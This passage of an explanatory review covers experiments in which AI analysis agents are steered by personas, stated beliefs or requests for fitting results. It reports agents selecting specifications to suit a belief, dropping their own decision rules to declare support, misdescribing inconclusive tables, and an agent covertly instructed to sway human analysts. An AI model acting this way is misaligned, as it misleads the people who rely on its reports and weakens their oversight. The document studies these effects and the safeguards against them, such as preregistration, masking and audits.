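Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether a stated belief changes the results and found no effect. They used the immigration question and data from the same international survey as Miao and colleagues. They opened the instructions with a sentence describing the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and therefore favours tougher laws. For both Claude Code and Codex, the average estimate was −0.008 without this sentence and −0.007 with it. Verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 of 20 runs for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 of 20 for Codex. Chance could easily produce changes of this size, but 20 runs per condition would also usually miss a real increase from 10 to 25 percent.

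Alizadeh and colleagues argue that the belief did change the agents' methods, in ways that happened to leave the estimates alone. Claude Code included Italy in 37.5 percentage points more of its analyses, for instance, and Codex used a model with separate terms for countries and years 28.3 points more often. The evidence for this is thin. If about half of all runs make a certain choice, the difference between two sets of 20 runs has a standard error of

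√(0.25/20 + 0.25/20) ≈ 0.16,

or 16 percentage points. Among the 193 decisions they recorded, some differences of more than 30 points should turn up by luck. They acknowledge that none of the individual shifts is statistically detectable, and the shifts in one agent were unrelated to those in the other. The agents also didn't move towards the choices that Borjas and Breznau had linked to anti-immigration teams. The simplest reading is that the sentence did very little.

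The experiments differed in more than their results:

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeated with GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
| The belief | a paragraph, with a reminder in every round | one sentence at the start |
| What agents heard about earlier research | that it generally fits their belief | that an earlier study found no general effect |
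| Comparison | two opposing beliefs | one belief and no stated belief |
| Order of work | ten rounds, each with earlier results in view | a written plan before any analysis, then the analysis |
| Specifications per run | 100 | about 53 (Claude Code) and 18 (Codex) with neutral instructions |
| Estimate that counts | the one the agent picked | the average of all it submitted |

Both studies covered the same subject, so that can't explain the conflict. Miao and colleagues still found a gap when they fixed the estimand, so it didn't depend on agents redefining the question. The gap also appeared with both Claude Code and Codex, so the brand of agent doesn't explain the conflict either. Miao and colleagues didn't test the newer models that Alizadeh and colleagues used, which may be harder to steer.

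The order of work is the most convincing explanation. Alizadeh and colleagues forbade their agents to run any analysis before writing a plan, then told them to follow it exactly and not to tune the results. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, the specifications that the agents designed before seeing any results also showed almost no gap, so the two studies agree at the stage where they can be compared. The gap arose in later rounds, which Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment didn't have.

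In every round, the agents received both more results and another reminder of their perspective, so either might have widened the gap. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give identical agents the same belief and vary only whether they may revise the analysis after seeing results.

The reporting rule probably also matters. An agent that picks one specification out of 100 can let its belief guide the choice, and the selection step did widen the gap. Averaging everything an agent submitted removes most of that effect. But it wouldn't have removed the whole gap between Miao and colleagues' agents, whose average specifications had already diverged by round 10. Averaging therefore explains the conflict only in combination with the order of work.

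Explanations for the remaining differences are conjecture. Two opposing beliefs may shift results in opposite directions, so comparing them can show twice the gap that comparing either with neutral agents would. An anti-immigration belief may have had little room to change the results on this question, because 71 percent of the reviewed specifications in Miao and colleagues' experiment gave a negative estimate anyway. An agent told of an earlier null result may also be less likely to report an effect. These explanations are plausible, but neither study varied the factors separately.

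Bertran and colleagues' results fall in between. Their analysts could revise their work after seeing results, and each reported a primary test, which left room for both exploration and selection. Still, a hint about plausibility had little effect. A hint may be weaker than a persona, or a stated belief may have much effect only when paired with an explicit instruction to keep searching.

If the analyst first writes a plan and then sticks to it, one remark from the shop manager about what she expects is unlikely to change much. The risk is greater if she says she is fairly sure the price rise hurt sales, then asks the analyst to try a range of approaches and report the main finding. That request sounds diligent and isn't improper, but it combines a stated belief, a search and a single reported result, which is the combination in which the opposing personas diverged.

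### Whether more capable models resist better

If better models were harder to steer, the problem would shrink as models improved. Allen and Peterson give arguments for and against expecting this. A capable analyst should be better at telling relevant information from irrelevant cues, and a conclusion based on a good understanding of the data should be harder to dislodge. But a capable analyst also knows more defensible ways to analyse the same file, and is better at inferring what the user hopes to hear.

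Allen and Peterson gave fourteen models invented data on hospital prices to analyse, which allowed them to build in the right answer. The data covered 50 hospitals before and after 18 of them merged. The effect of a merger differed between subgroups and took time to appear, so an analyst had real choices to make. Some of the models also received cues about which outcome was wanted. The cues contained no information about hospitals or prices, so a reliable analyst should have ignored them. Allen and Peterson use "intelligence" for the ability to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions, and "integrity" for the stability of that conclusion under such cues.

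The frontier models that were most accurate under neutral instructions often also shifted their conclusions the most. This is more informative than a disagreement between two personas, because the correct answer was known and the shift led away from it. In the immigration data, nobody can say which camp was nearer the truth, or whether a belief moved an agent towards it.

Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because a model that is right 90 percent of the time has far more correct conclusions to lose than one that is right 30 percent of the time. The better model can therefore fall further even if both are equally suggestible. The experiment also covers only one kind of problem, and "often" allows for some accurate models that were not swayed. Still, the pattern makes it risky to assume that the agents of Alizadeh and colleagues ignored their stated belief because they ran on newer and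 more capable models. A company that chooses an AI analyst for its accuracy on neutral test problems also cannot tell from that score how the analyst will respond when a manager mentions the answer she hopes for.

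## How a written conclusion can depart from its estimates, and how readers use it

After fitting its models, an AI analyst uses a decision rule to turn the estimates into a verdict, then puts that verdict into a sentence for the person who asked the question. One such rule is to call the hypothesis supported if the main estimate is negative and p is below 0.05. The analyst may write the rule down before it sees any results, make one up afterwards, or never state one. Without a stated rule, the reader can't tell which results would have led to a different answer.

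### From six estimates to one verdict

Suppose the shop manager's analyst estimates the effect of the price rise separately for six groups of products. The figures are invented, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points:

| Product group | Change in units sold | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Shoes | −5.2% | 0.009 |
| Coats | −3.0% | 0.13 |
| Bags | −2.4% | 0.23 |
| Shirts | −1.6% | 0.42 |
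| Hats | −0.8% | 0.69 |
| Socks | +1.0% | 0.62 |

The rule used to judge these numbers determines whether they support the claim that the price rise reduced sales. In the next table, "significant" means a fall with p below 0.05, and "most" means at least four of the six. The second-to-last column shows how often each rule would give the verdict "supported" if the price rise had no effect. The last column shows how often it would do so if the price rise caused a fall that each test had a 50% chance of detecting. Both columns treat the six estimates as independent.

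| Decision rule | Verdict here | "Supported" with no effect | "Supported" with a real fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four of six are significant | not supported | under 0.001% | 34% |
| Any one is significant | supported | 14% | 98% |
| Most point downwards | supported | 34% | over 99.9% |

If there is no effect, each of the six tests has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a significant fall, so the second rule gives a false alarm about 14 percent of the time (1 − 0.975⁶). Each estimate is also equally likely to be above or below zero. Of the 64 possible patterns of signs, 22 have at least four negatives, so the third rule gives a false alarm about 34 percent of the time.

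The first rule almost never produces a false positive but misses most real falls of this size, while the third detects nearly all of them but often produces false positives. An analyst could defend any of the three rules for some purpose. Choosing one before seeing the table means accepting its weaknesses along with its strengths, but an analyst who sees the table first can choose whichever rule gives the conclusion they want.

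Averaging the six estimates gives −2.0 percent and, unlike counting, takes their sizes into account. But the analyst still has to choose what correlation to assume between the estimates. The p-value of the average is about 0.01 if they are independent and about 0.19 if their correlation is 0.5, which is plausible when the same customers buy both shoes and socks.

The AI also chooses how to word its conclusion. "Sales fell in five of six product groups" and "five of six product groups showed no significant change" are both true of this table, but a manager would probably react quite differently to them.

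### Verdicts that changed while the estimates stayed put

In an experiment on immigration and social policy, Alizadeh and colleagues asked AI agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The estimates barely moved compared with those produced under neutral instructions, but Claude Code's conclusions changed substantially. The researchers read the conclusion of every run and coded whether it supported the hypothesis. Claude Code found support in 2 of 20 runs with neutral instructions and in 18 of 20 when asked for fitting results. Codex went from 3 to 5, a change that chance could easily produce.

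The paper attributes Claude Code's change mainly to missing decision rules. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans had a section on what would count as support, and six of the 20 set a demanding count, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. With the request, only eight of 20 plans had such a section, and only two set a demanding count. At least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule then concluded that the hypothesis was supported, compared with two of nine under neutral instructions. In three other cases, the agent loosened its criterion. One run introduced a count after seeing the results and declared support because 16 of 18 main effects pointed in the expected direction. Another relied on a looser count instead of the test its own main specification called for, which was not significant.

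Missing rules can't be the whole explanation. If 18 runs found support and 10 to 12 of those had no rule, then 6 to 8 of the 8 runs with a rule also found support. Under neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. If the request had only reduced the number of plans with a rule, about 3 runs would have found support (12 × 2/9 ≈ 2.7). Codex is another counterexample, since none of its 20 neutral plans contained a rule and its verdicts still hardly changed.

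The number of Claude Code's conclusions that quoted the rule from the plan fell from ten to two. A rule in a plan seems to do little good if the analyst can ignore it when writing the conclusion.

Claude Code did roughly what the instruction asked, so the result is better evidence that it follows instructions than that it has a bias of its own. The conclusion could mislead a later reader who receives it without the instruction.

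This finding concerns one model, Claude Opus 4.7, so it is unclear how long it will hold. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated Miao and colleagues' experiment with opposing personas and found a similar gap with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in line with its persona. However, Gunsilius and colleagues did not test Alizadeh and colleagues' request, and GPT-6-Luna still selected heavily when asked for a compelling finding.

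Human analysts' conclusions don't follow closely from their estimates either. Alizadeh and colleagues report that in the immigration study by Breznau and colleagues, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the deviance in the teams' conclusions. Deviance measures how badly a model predicts a categorical outcome, here whether a team called the hypothesis supported, rejected or not testable.

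That remainder doesn't measure bias, because two teams with one significant test in six could reach opposite verdicts by applying different rules from the table above, and a team may have good reason to trust its main model more than its side checks. Nobody asked the human teams to favour one verdict, so the study can't show how they would have responded to the request that changed Claude Code's conclusions.

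### One table described in four ways

Claude Code chose both its models and its words. Balani and Panda isolated the words by giving a language model finished tables of results, which left it nothing to decide except how to describe them. They used four tables:

- a real effect;
- an apparent effect that disappeared after a check for the length of the responses under study (a confound, meaning something else that explains the result);
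- no effect, in a study large enough to have found one;
- no clear effect, in a study of 24 observations, which is too small to tell.

With each table came one of four instructions. The first asked for a balanced description and the second for complete honesty. The third told the model to be brutally critical and look only for weaknesses. The fourth told it to search persistently for anything that might make the results meaningful. None of them asked for a false statement. Balani and Panda collected 30 responses for each combination, 480 in total. A second language model compared each response with the correct reading of the table and judged whether the factual claim was wrong and whether the tone had shifted. These are the shares with a wrong factual claim:

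| | Balanced | Honest | Brutally critical | Looking for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Confounded effect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large study | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| No clear effect, small study | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

Balani and Panda emphasize the two highest figures, which account for 59 of the 88 wrong claims. Another 21 come from critical descriptions of the small study, so a study too small to settle a question was easy to misdescribe in more than one way.

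The 100 percent figure makes the responses look worse than they were. Most of them correctly declined to claim an effect and mentioned the small sample. Their mistake was to call the result a clean or credible null, as if the study had shown that there was no effect. For the shop, this would be like telling the manager that the price didn't matter when the confidence interval runs from −9 to +5 percent, which can't rule out a serious loss.

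When the effect was real, the critical instruction led the model to call a solid result suspect, for instance because of the sample size or because the effect was so similar across tasks. The model had been told to give only weaknesses, so here too it was partly following instructions.

The confounded table was the hardest to misdescribe, perhaps because it marked the result as failing the check in every group of tasks. The correct reading was also negative, so the instruction to be critical could do little to distort it.

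Tone changed in more cases than the facts did. Critical instructions changed the tone in 83 to 100 percent of responses, regardless of what the table contained. The search for significance changed it in 90 percent or more of responses about the two studies without a clear effect, 47 percent of those about the study with a real effect, and 13 percent of those about the study with a confounded effect.

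Asking for honesty may even have a drawback. For the small study, the honest descriptions contained an average of 1.6 hedging words and the balanced ones 6.8. Four of the 30 honest descriptions made a wrong claim, compared with one balanced description. That difference may well be due to chance, but a request for plain speech seems to remove hedges, some of which are needed to describe an inconclusive result accurately.

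Balani and Panda name neither the model nor the judge, and they used only one table for each pattern. The 30 responses in a cell therefore show how consistently one model describes one table, not how models describe real effects in general. The judge was supposed to label a shift as tone only if the conclusion was essentially right, yet it gave that label to every response in the cell with 97 percent wrong claims. The figures for tone are best read as covering any change of tone, even one that came with a factual error.

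### What the opening of a report leaves out

A report can contain a proper warning and still mislead someone who reads only the first paragraph. An analyst that runs many tests can correct its p-value for them, most simply by multiplying it by the number of tests. Gunsilius and colleagues looked for such corrections in reports on simulated data with no real effects, so every significant finding was a false alarm. GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 corrected nearly all of their significant findings, and GPT-6-Luna corrected 58 percent.

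Depending on the agent, the opening of the report gave the corrected p-value for only 7 to 25 percent of the significant findings. Between 31 and 85 percent of the openings gave no concrete reason to doubt the finding. The agents had mostly noticed the problem and addressed it somewhere in the report, so a reader who finished it would have been much better informed than one who stopped early.

### How people check an AI analysis

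In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 professionals at a large software company check analyses by Code Interpreter, an early OpenAI tool that let ChatGPT run code on a user's file. The participants could read the AI's explanation and code, and sort and filter the data at each stage.

Most of these analyses contained mistakes even though their code ran. The AI was asked how many items, meaning distinct products, bought in November had been returned, but it counted units. When asked for the best-rated Nivea products, it missed those filed under "Nivea Men".

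Participants often began by reading what the AI had done and turned to the data once something looked wrong. This works well for mistakes that show up in the explanation, but less well for those visible only in the data. Someone who reads that the analysis excludes refunded orders has no particular reason to open the file and discover that the code missed refunds with a different label.

Many of them also had limited ability to read code, as 13 of the 22 could write simple programs at best. Knowledge of the subject may help more. Anthropic found in its data on Claude Code that subject expertise, rather than coding skill, made people more effective users, and that experts recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. For example, a buyer who knows that the shop sells Nivea Men will notice that it is missing without reading the Python code.

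Gu and colleagues asked participants to check analyses, told them that the answer might be wrong, and warmed them up with an analysis that contained a deliberate error. Most participants then spent about 40 minutes on one to three analyses. The study therefore cannot show how often the same people check analyses on a working day. It is also from 2023, and each analysis consisted of a few operations on a table, whereas a current agent may fit dozens of models before it writes a conclusion. People don't always check human work carefully either. Gu and colleagues mention earlier research in which some data scientists trusted a colleague's analysis enough that they might not have looked through the code.

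### When the analyst adopts the agent's choice

Someone who works alongside an agent can question each choice as it comes up, which should be a better safeguard than reading a finished report. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic tested this in *Who's aligned to whom?*, published in October 2026. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, fifty analysts with experience in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for farms and then had to recommend whether a fictional cooperative should expand it or end it.

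The task contained four analytic choices, each with two reasonable options. One was how to measure productivity, for example by harvest per hectare or harvest per unit of cost, as The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* explains. The others were the method of comparison, which farms to count and how to weight them. For each choice, the researchers tossed a coin to pick an option and secretly told the agent to argue for it. The agent was not allowed to distort the data and had to back down if the evidence went against that option.

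The analysts chose the agent's option in 86 percent of cases. Without any influence, the coin toss would have made that 50 percent. A simple calculation turns the figure into an effect. If people pick an option 86 percent of the time when the agent favours it, they pick it 14 percent of the time when the agent favours the other one, taking the average over both options. The agent's preference therefore moved the choice by

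86 − 14 = 72 percentage points.

Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the share as 92 percent for the choice of productivity measure, 90 percent for the weighting, 82 percent for the comparison and 81 percent for which farms to count.

Some of this could reflect analysts who had no view and took the first sensible suggestion. But according to Mediafax, analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued for its choice changed their minds 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6 percent of the time when it agreed.

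Afterwards, 77 percent of the analysts used at least one of the agent's arguments to explain their choices, sometimes nearly word for word, and 15 percent mentioned where the arguments came from. Of those who answered the final questionnaire, 52 percent thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Someone who receives such an explanation from a colleague would naturally take it as a sign that the colleague had thought the matter through independently.

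Experts misjudged how much outside information influenced them before AI agents existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, recounts an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices on property listings. The asking price swayed estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience as much as it swayed students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgement.

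TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that following a convincing and sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's independence. That is fair, since both options were reasonable and choosing the agent's was not in itself an error. But a coin flip determined which argument the analyst heard. Outside the experiment, the model's own habits would determine it. Nearly all of Gao and Xiao's Codex agents, for example, preferred counting shares to counting dollars. If analysts adopt those habits as readily, having a different person supervise each analysis would add much less variety than one would expect.

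The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expansion, 54 percent of the analysts recommended expanding the programme, compared with 36 percent when it favoured something else. According to TecnoAndroid, this effect was significant in an unadjusted comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main model, which adjusted for some of the participants' characteristics (p = 0.069). Both tests were one-sided.

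According to Obozrevatel, the researchers' explanation is that by this stage the analysts had a numerical result and a threshold to compare it with, a 3 to 4 percent improvement in productivity. The experiment didn't include a version without the threshold, so it can't show how much the threshold helped. The four earlier choices had also already influenced the result, and comparing it with a threshold doesn't remove that influence.

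Anthropic was studying its own product, used a single invented task, and deliberately made the agents' preferences stronger than normal. An agent that mentions a default without arguing for it would probably persuade fewer people. Working with an agent may also have prevented mistakes. Six of the 11 analysts who chose to work without one made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one. The analysts without an agent also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65, but they were less experienced on average, so the agent may not have caused either difference.

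### What people do with a finished report

Less experienced readers may be even easier to persuade. In five experiments, Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro gave 3,132 people difficult questions and let them answer that they didn't know. Some participants also saw a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI. TecnoAndroid reports that these participants said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only a little. However, the experiments used questions with a correct answer, not data analyses with a report and code that a suspicious reader could inspect.

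People use AI in large part to save time, but checking its results takes time. Anthropic had an AI system interview 125 scientists about their work, and The Decoder's *70% of creative professionals fear stigma over AI use, Anthropic study finds* reports that the time spent checking results often cancelled out the time saved. If so, people under pressure have a strong reason to skip the check, though interviews of 10 to 15 minutes can't establish how many do.

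The evidence is thinnest on real decisions. None of these experiments followed a person who received a finished AI analysis, had something to lose, and was free to open the code, redo the work, ask for a second analysis or just read the first paragraph. Gu and colleagues told their participants to check, and the farming cooperative was fictional. Nobody had to act on the verdicts that Alizadeh and colleagues coded or the descriptions that Balani and Panda collected. Any estimate of how many managers look beyond the summary, or how often a misleading summary changes what they do, would therefore be a guess. But people can act on an analysis before anyone checks it, since politicians were already citing Reinhart and Rogoff's debt averages before Herndon obtained the spreadsheet.

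## What advance plans and expert review can catch

If people act on an analysis before anyone checks it, it is best to limit the analyst's freedom before there is a result to like or dislike. Researchers can write down the analysis in advance, hide the outcomes while they make their choices, or hold back part of the data for one final test. These controls all come from work with human analysts.

### A plan written before the results

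A useful plan settles the choices that could change the answer. For the online shop, it might read:

- estimand: the percentage change that the higher price caused in the units existing customers bought in the eight weeks after 1 March;
- exclusions: staff purchases and refunded orders. Wholesale buyers stay in, and a second figure shows the result without them;
- model: compare regions where the price rose with regions where it did not, and treat all orders from one customer as related;
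- decision rule: write "reduced" if the whole 95 percent confidence interval lies below zero, and "no clear evidence" if it includes zero.

With the estimate of −4.1 percent, the verdict depends on the third line of the plan, which covers how to treat orders from the same customer. If the analyst treats every order as separate evidence, the interval ends at −0.4 and the verdict is "reduced". If orders from one customer count as related, the interval extends to +0.8 and the verdict is "no clear evidence". The analyst has to write that line before knowing which verdict it will produce.

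Preregistration means filing an advance analysis plan with an outside registry that records the date. The analyst can still run other analyses later, but a reader can tell them apart from the planned test.

### Hiding the outcomes

In a masked analysis, the analyst works with the real file but can't see which answer each choice supports. For the sixteen customers in the earlier invented dataset, removing the price column leaves only the orders: 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 and 38. The analyst can notice the big buyer and decide on an outlier rule without knowing that dropping the 38 turns a difference of +2 units into −2. Once the rule and the code are final, someone restores the price column and runs the code once.

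Masking has to be done in the data file itself, because telling an agent to ignore a column does little if the agent can still open it. Even then, an analyst who knows where the shop's one wholesale buyer is based can guess the group. Masking also fails when the model has learned the answer in training, as with the AI analysts that Bertran and colleagues found repeating published findings from memory.

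### Data held back for one test

Holding data back allows the analyst to search freely in one part. Suppose the shop splits its customers at random into halves A and B and gives the analyst only A. The analyst tries whatever it likes, settles on an analysis Q, and then runs Q once on B. Because Q depends only on A, chance patterns in B can't have influenced the choice. If the true effect is zero and the test is valid,

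Pr(p_q(B) ≤ α | Q = q) ≤ α,

which is the guarantee that an analyst loses by choosing and testing on the same data.

Splitting the data reduces precision. With half the customers, the standard error is about √2 times as large, rising from 1.9 to 2.7. If the true effect were −4.1 percent, the chance of a significant result would fall from about 58 to about 33 percent. The second half can also serve as a fresh check only once. An analyst who gets p = 0.20 on B, revises the model and tries B again is searching B for a result. Bertran and colleagues cite theoretical work by Dwork and others showing that repeated use of one dataset can produce conclusions that fit only that dataset, even if each step looks sound.

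Testing on held-back data removes findings that are due to chance, but it doesn't rule out misleading conclusions drawn from differences that are real in both halves. If units sold fell and revenue rose, an analyst who wants bad news can choose units in half A, and the fall will also appear in half B. If a rival shop opened in the regions where the price rose, its effect will be in both halves too.

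### How drug trials combine these controls

Advance planning is most developed in clinical trials. Drug regulators and companies agreed on a guideline called E9 through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). The European Medicines Agency published it as *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), and the FDA published it as *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*.

In an invented trial, 400 patients receive either a new blood-pressure drug or a placebo. Before it starts, the company writes a protocol whose statistical section describes the main features of the analysis. A more detailed statistical analysis plan can follow later. According to EUPATI's *Statistical Analysis Plan*, a guide from a European patient-education body, the plan should name the main and secondary outcomes, the methods, the comparisons, the significance levels and the set of patients to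 analyse. Choosing that set requires an exclusion rule. If 30 patients stop taking their tablets, the company could count all patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to, or only those who followed the treatment. The results can differ because the patients who stop may be the ones the drug made ill.

After the last patient finishes the trial, the statisticians check the data before they know who took the drug, a step E9 calls a blind review. They might find a blood pressure of 310, for example, and have to decide whether it is a typing error. The team then updates the plan, finalises it and records the date before learning which group each patient was in. *Statistical Data Analysis*, a UK guidance page for trial teams, also says to finalise the plan before unblinding. The report then has to list departures from the plan and explain how to interpret any unplanned analysis. *ICH Statistical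 Principles for clinical trials E9*, a summary by the European research network ECRIN, includes both topics.

EUPATI explains that the company submits the plan to the regulator and attaches it to the final report, and that auditors check the analysis against it. Because other people hold the plan, the company can't quietly replace it. The company also writes the first version before any outcomes exist and makes late changes without knowing whom they favour.

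### Why a plan binds an AI analyst less than it seems

The shop manager has none of these arrangements. Her file already exists, nobody has masked it, and nobody else has a copy of the plan. An AI analyst could run a hundred specifications, pick one that gives the desired result, and then write a plan that describes it. She could also do this herself, without quite meaning to, by starting a new session whenever she disliked the last one's results. The date on the plan shows when someone saved it, but they may already have seen results by then.

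People could always cheat in this way, but it used to take effort. In Miao and colleagues' experiment with opposing personas, an agent needed about 15 minutes and $1.68 to fit 100 specifications. At that rate, twenty private runs would produce 2,000 specifications for about $34, and the record of a single session would show at most 100 of them.

Even an honest plan leaves choices open. The plan above doesn't mention blank regions, duplicate accounts or refunds that the file labels "REFUNDED". Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand for every analyst, yet in the US election surveys the estimates that passed their audit ran from negative to positive. The analysts had used different regression methods and standard errors, included different numbers of control variables, and combined the election years differently. When analysts worked from one red-card team's documented method, the remaining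 choices did not change the conclusion. A detailed plan can therefore remove most of the variation in results, at least for the red-card analysis.

The analyst may also depart from the plan, as Claude Code did when it left its own decision rule out of its conclusions. In a drug trial, an auditor would look for such departures. For the shop, a second AI agent could compare the plan with the code in minutes if someone asked it to.

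The manager can follow trial practice more closely by giving the AI analyst only the column names and a description of the file, asking for a plan and complete code, and sending both to a colleague before anyone opens the data. The code will probably break on something unexpected, and she can then have it repaired on a masked copy of the data, as a trial team would in its blind review.

### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

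Some researchers want to extend preregistration to studies in which AI produces the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for experiments whose subjects are AI agents. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses studies in which language models label text. A researcher can reword the labelling prompt until the labels give the desired result, and an ordinary preregistration doesn't prevent this because the researcher can test prompts on the model before registering.

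One solution is to commit to a model that nobody can try yet. The researcher refines the prompt and settings on current models, then registers them with a rule for which future models qualify. The researcher then runs the real analysis on the first qualifying model released after registration. The rule has to be exact enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model qualifies.

To test this, Thomas and colleagues used two questions with known answers. The first was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written, which should be none. The second was how often the later day had fewer calories in 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, which should be about half the time. They tried 11 prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a result as a "hack" if at least 3 percent of the reviews came out as AI-written, or if the later day came out lower in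 calories in at least 53 percent of pairs. They then checked whether a setup that produced a hack on one model also produced one on the next. The last column below is a rough calculation, from their full results, of what to expect if a hack on one model did not help predict a hack on the next.

| Task | Hacks among valid combinations | Did not recur on the next model | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
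| Peer reviews | 23 of 186 | 17 (74%) | 88% |
| Food diaries | 44 of 173 | 32 (73%) | 75% |

In the food diaries, a hack that had worked on one model had almost no advantage on the next, which the protocol depends on. But most of those hacks probably worked by luck. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in about 31 percent of attempts, and Thomas and colleagues note that a significant result would need 59 percent. The test is therefore weak evidence about a determined researcher who has found a prompt with a large effect. In the peer reviews, hacks carried over about twice as often as chance alone would suggest.

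Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of seven setups that had produced a hack on the last model released before registration, six failed to do so on Grok 4.20. Seven is a small number, but they made the prediction in advance. The protocol blocked at least 60 percent of hacks even when the researcher strategically picked the most promising setup, and it detected real effects about as often as repeating the measurement on the same model did. The typical wait for a new model was about ten days.

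Waiting for a better model would not have been enough to prevent hacking. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a hack with at least one of the 11 setups, so a researcher who could search the setups on a new model would often have found one. Someone could also register many setups privately and mention only the one that worked. Registries try to prevent this by blocking near-duplicates or making every registration public after a while.

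The idea works poorly when an AI analyses a finished table of numbers. A new model would produce new labels for the food diaries, but it would read the same sales file as the old one. If the manager already knows that units fell and revenue rose, she can write "measure sales in units" into her registered instructions, and any competent model will find the fall. Waiting for a new model would help mainly if the result depended on a quirk of the old one.

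### What reviewers make of a finished analysis

Most readers get involved only after the analysis is finished, when all they can do is have it reviewed. Miao and colleagues tested how much review helps by having AI and human reviewers judge analyses done by agents with opposing beliefs.

The reviewers read a structured summary of each analysis, covering the outcome, sample, controls, model and standard errors, which is about as much as they would learn from a published article. They judged whether the analysis contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. The AI reviewer, Codex on GPT-5.4, came from a different company than the analysts' model and passed 137 of 160 analyses, or 86 percent. Another AI agent had already checked each script and repaired its statistical inference where necessary, so the pass rate might have been lower without those repairs.

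Three people with PhD-level training in statistics then reviewed each of 40 analyses without knowing that an AI had written them. At least two of the three passed 31 of the analyses (78 percent). Individual reviewers passed 69 percent on average, and they often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that any two reviewers gave the same answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for two people who each passed 69 percent of analyses at random. They also imply that the panel split on roughly 24 of the 40 analyses.

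It is therefore hard to say that the experts found these analyses sound. They seldom agreed on which ones were unsound, and an analyst who fails with one reviewer has a good chance of passing with another. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40, but a majority of three reviewers who disagree this often is an unreliable standard.

The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing personas on any of the four questions. For a reader worried about steering, this matters more than the pass rate itself, because if steered and unsteered analyses pass equally often, a pass doesn't change the odds that someone steered the analysis. The reviewer had to judge the chosen method, and the pro-immigration and anti-immigration agents had both chosen methods that many statisticians would accept, so the similar pass rates weren't due to careless review.

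### Auditors who see the whole session

A reviewer who can read the whole session has a better chance of noticing a search. Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the full transcript of every run and scored each analysis on 13 points, such as whether it estimated the right quantity and whether the conclusion went further than the evidence. The researchers kept 3,303 of the 4,946 runs and excluded the other 33 percent. The exclusion rate depended on the instructions and on the model:

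| Analyst's model | Neutral instructions | Told to find support | Encouraged to p-hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 41% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 82% | 84% |
| All | 23% | 53% | 57% |

The auditor flagged specification search and exaggerated conclusions much more often in the steered runs, so the transcripts helped. But Haiku's runs failed almost as often with neutral instructions as with encouragement to p-hack, so an audit would hardly distinguish them. Sonnet's low rate under neutral instructions may reflect better work, or an auditor biased toward its own model's habits. Miao and colleagues avoided this possible bias by using another company's model as the reviewer.

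Excluding the failed runs narrowed but did not close the gap between sceptical and confirmation-seeking analysts. A user can also try again after a rejection. If 43 percent of p-hacked runs pass, a user needs 2.3 attempts on average to get one through (1/0.43), or about 1.5 with Haiku. An audit of only the successful session will miss the earlier attempts.

In fewer than 1 percent of analyses, the analyst reported support for the prediction when the estimate pointed the other way, or the reverse. The auditor also missed some of these simple mistakes. Bertran and colleagues fixed them with a short program that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction, and a company could run such a check on every report at almost no cost.

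### Feedback that spreads a choice

Peer review might also point analysts towards a better method. If one method were clearly best, their estimates should move closer together after review. Gao and Xiao gave each of their 150 trading-data agents written feedback from an AI reviewer and a chance to revise. Across the six questions, 42 percent of agents changed their measure, but the spread of estimates hardly changed. On trading volume, 41 percent moved towards the median estimate and 40 percent moved away.

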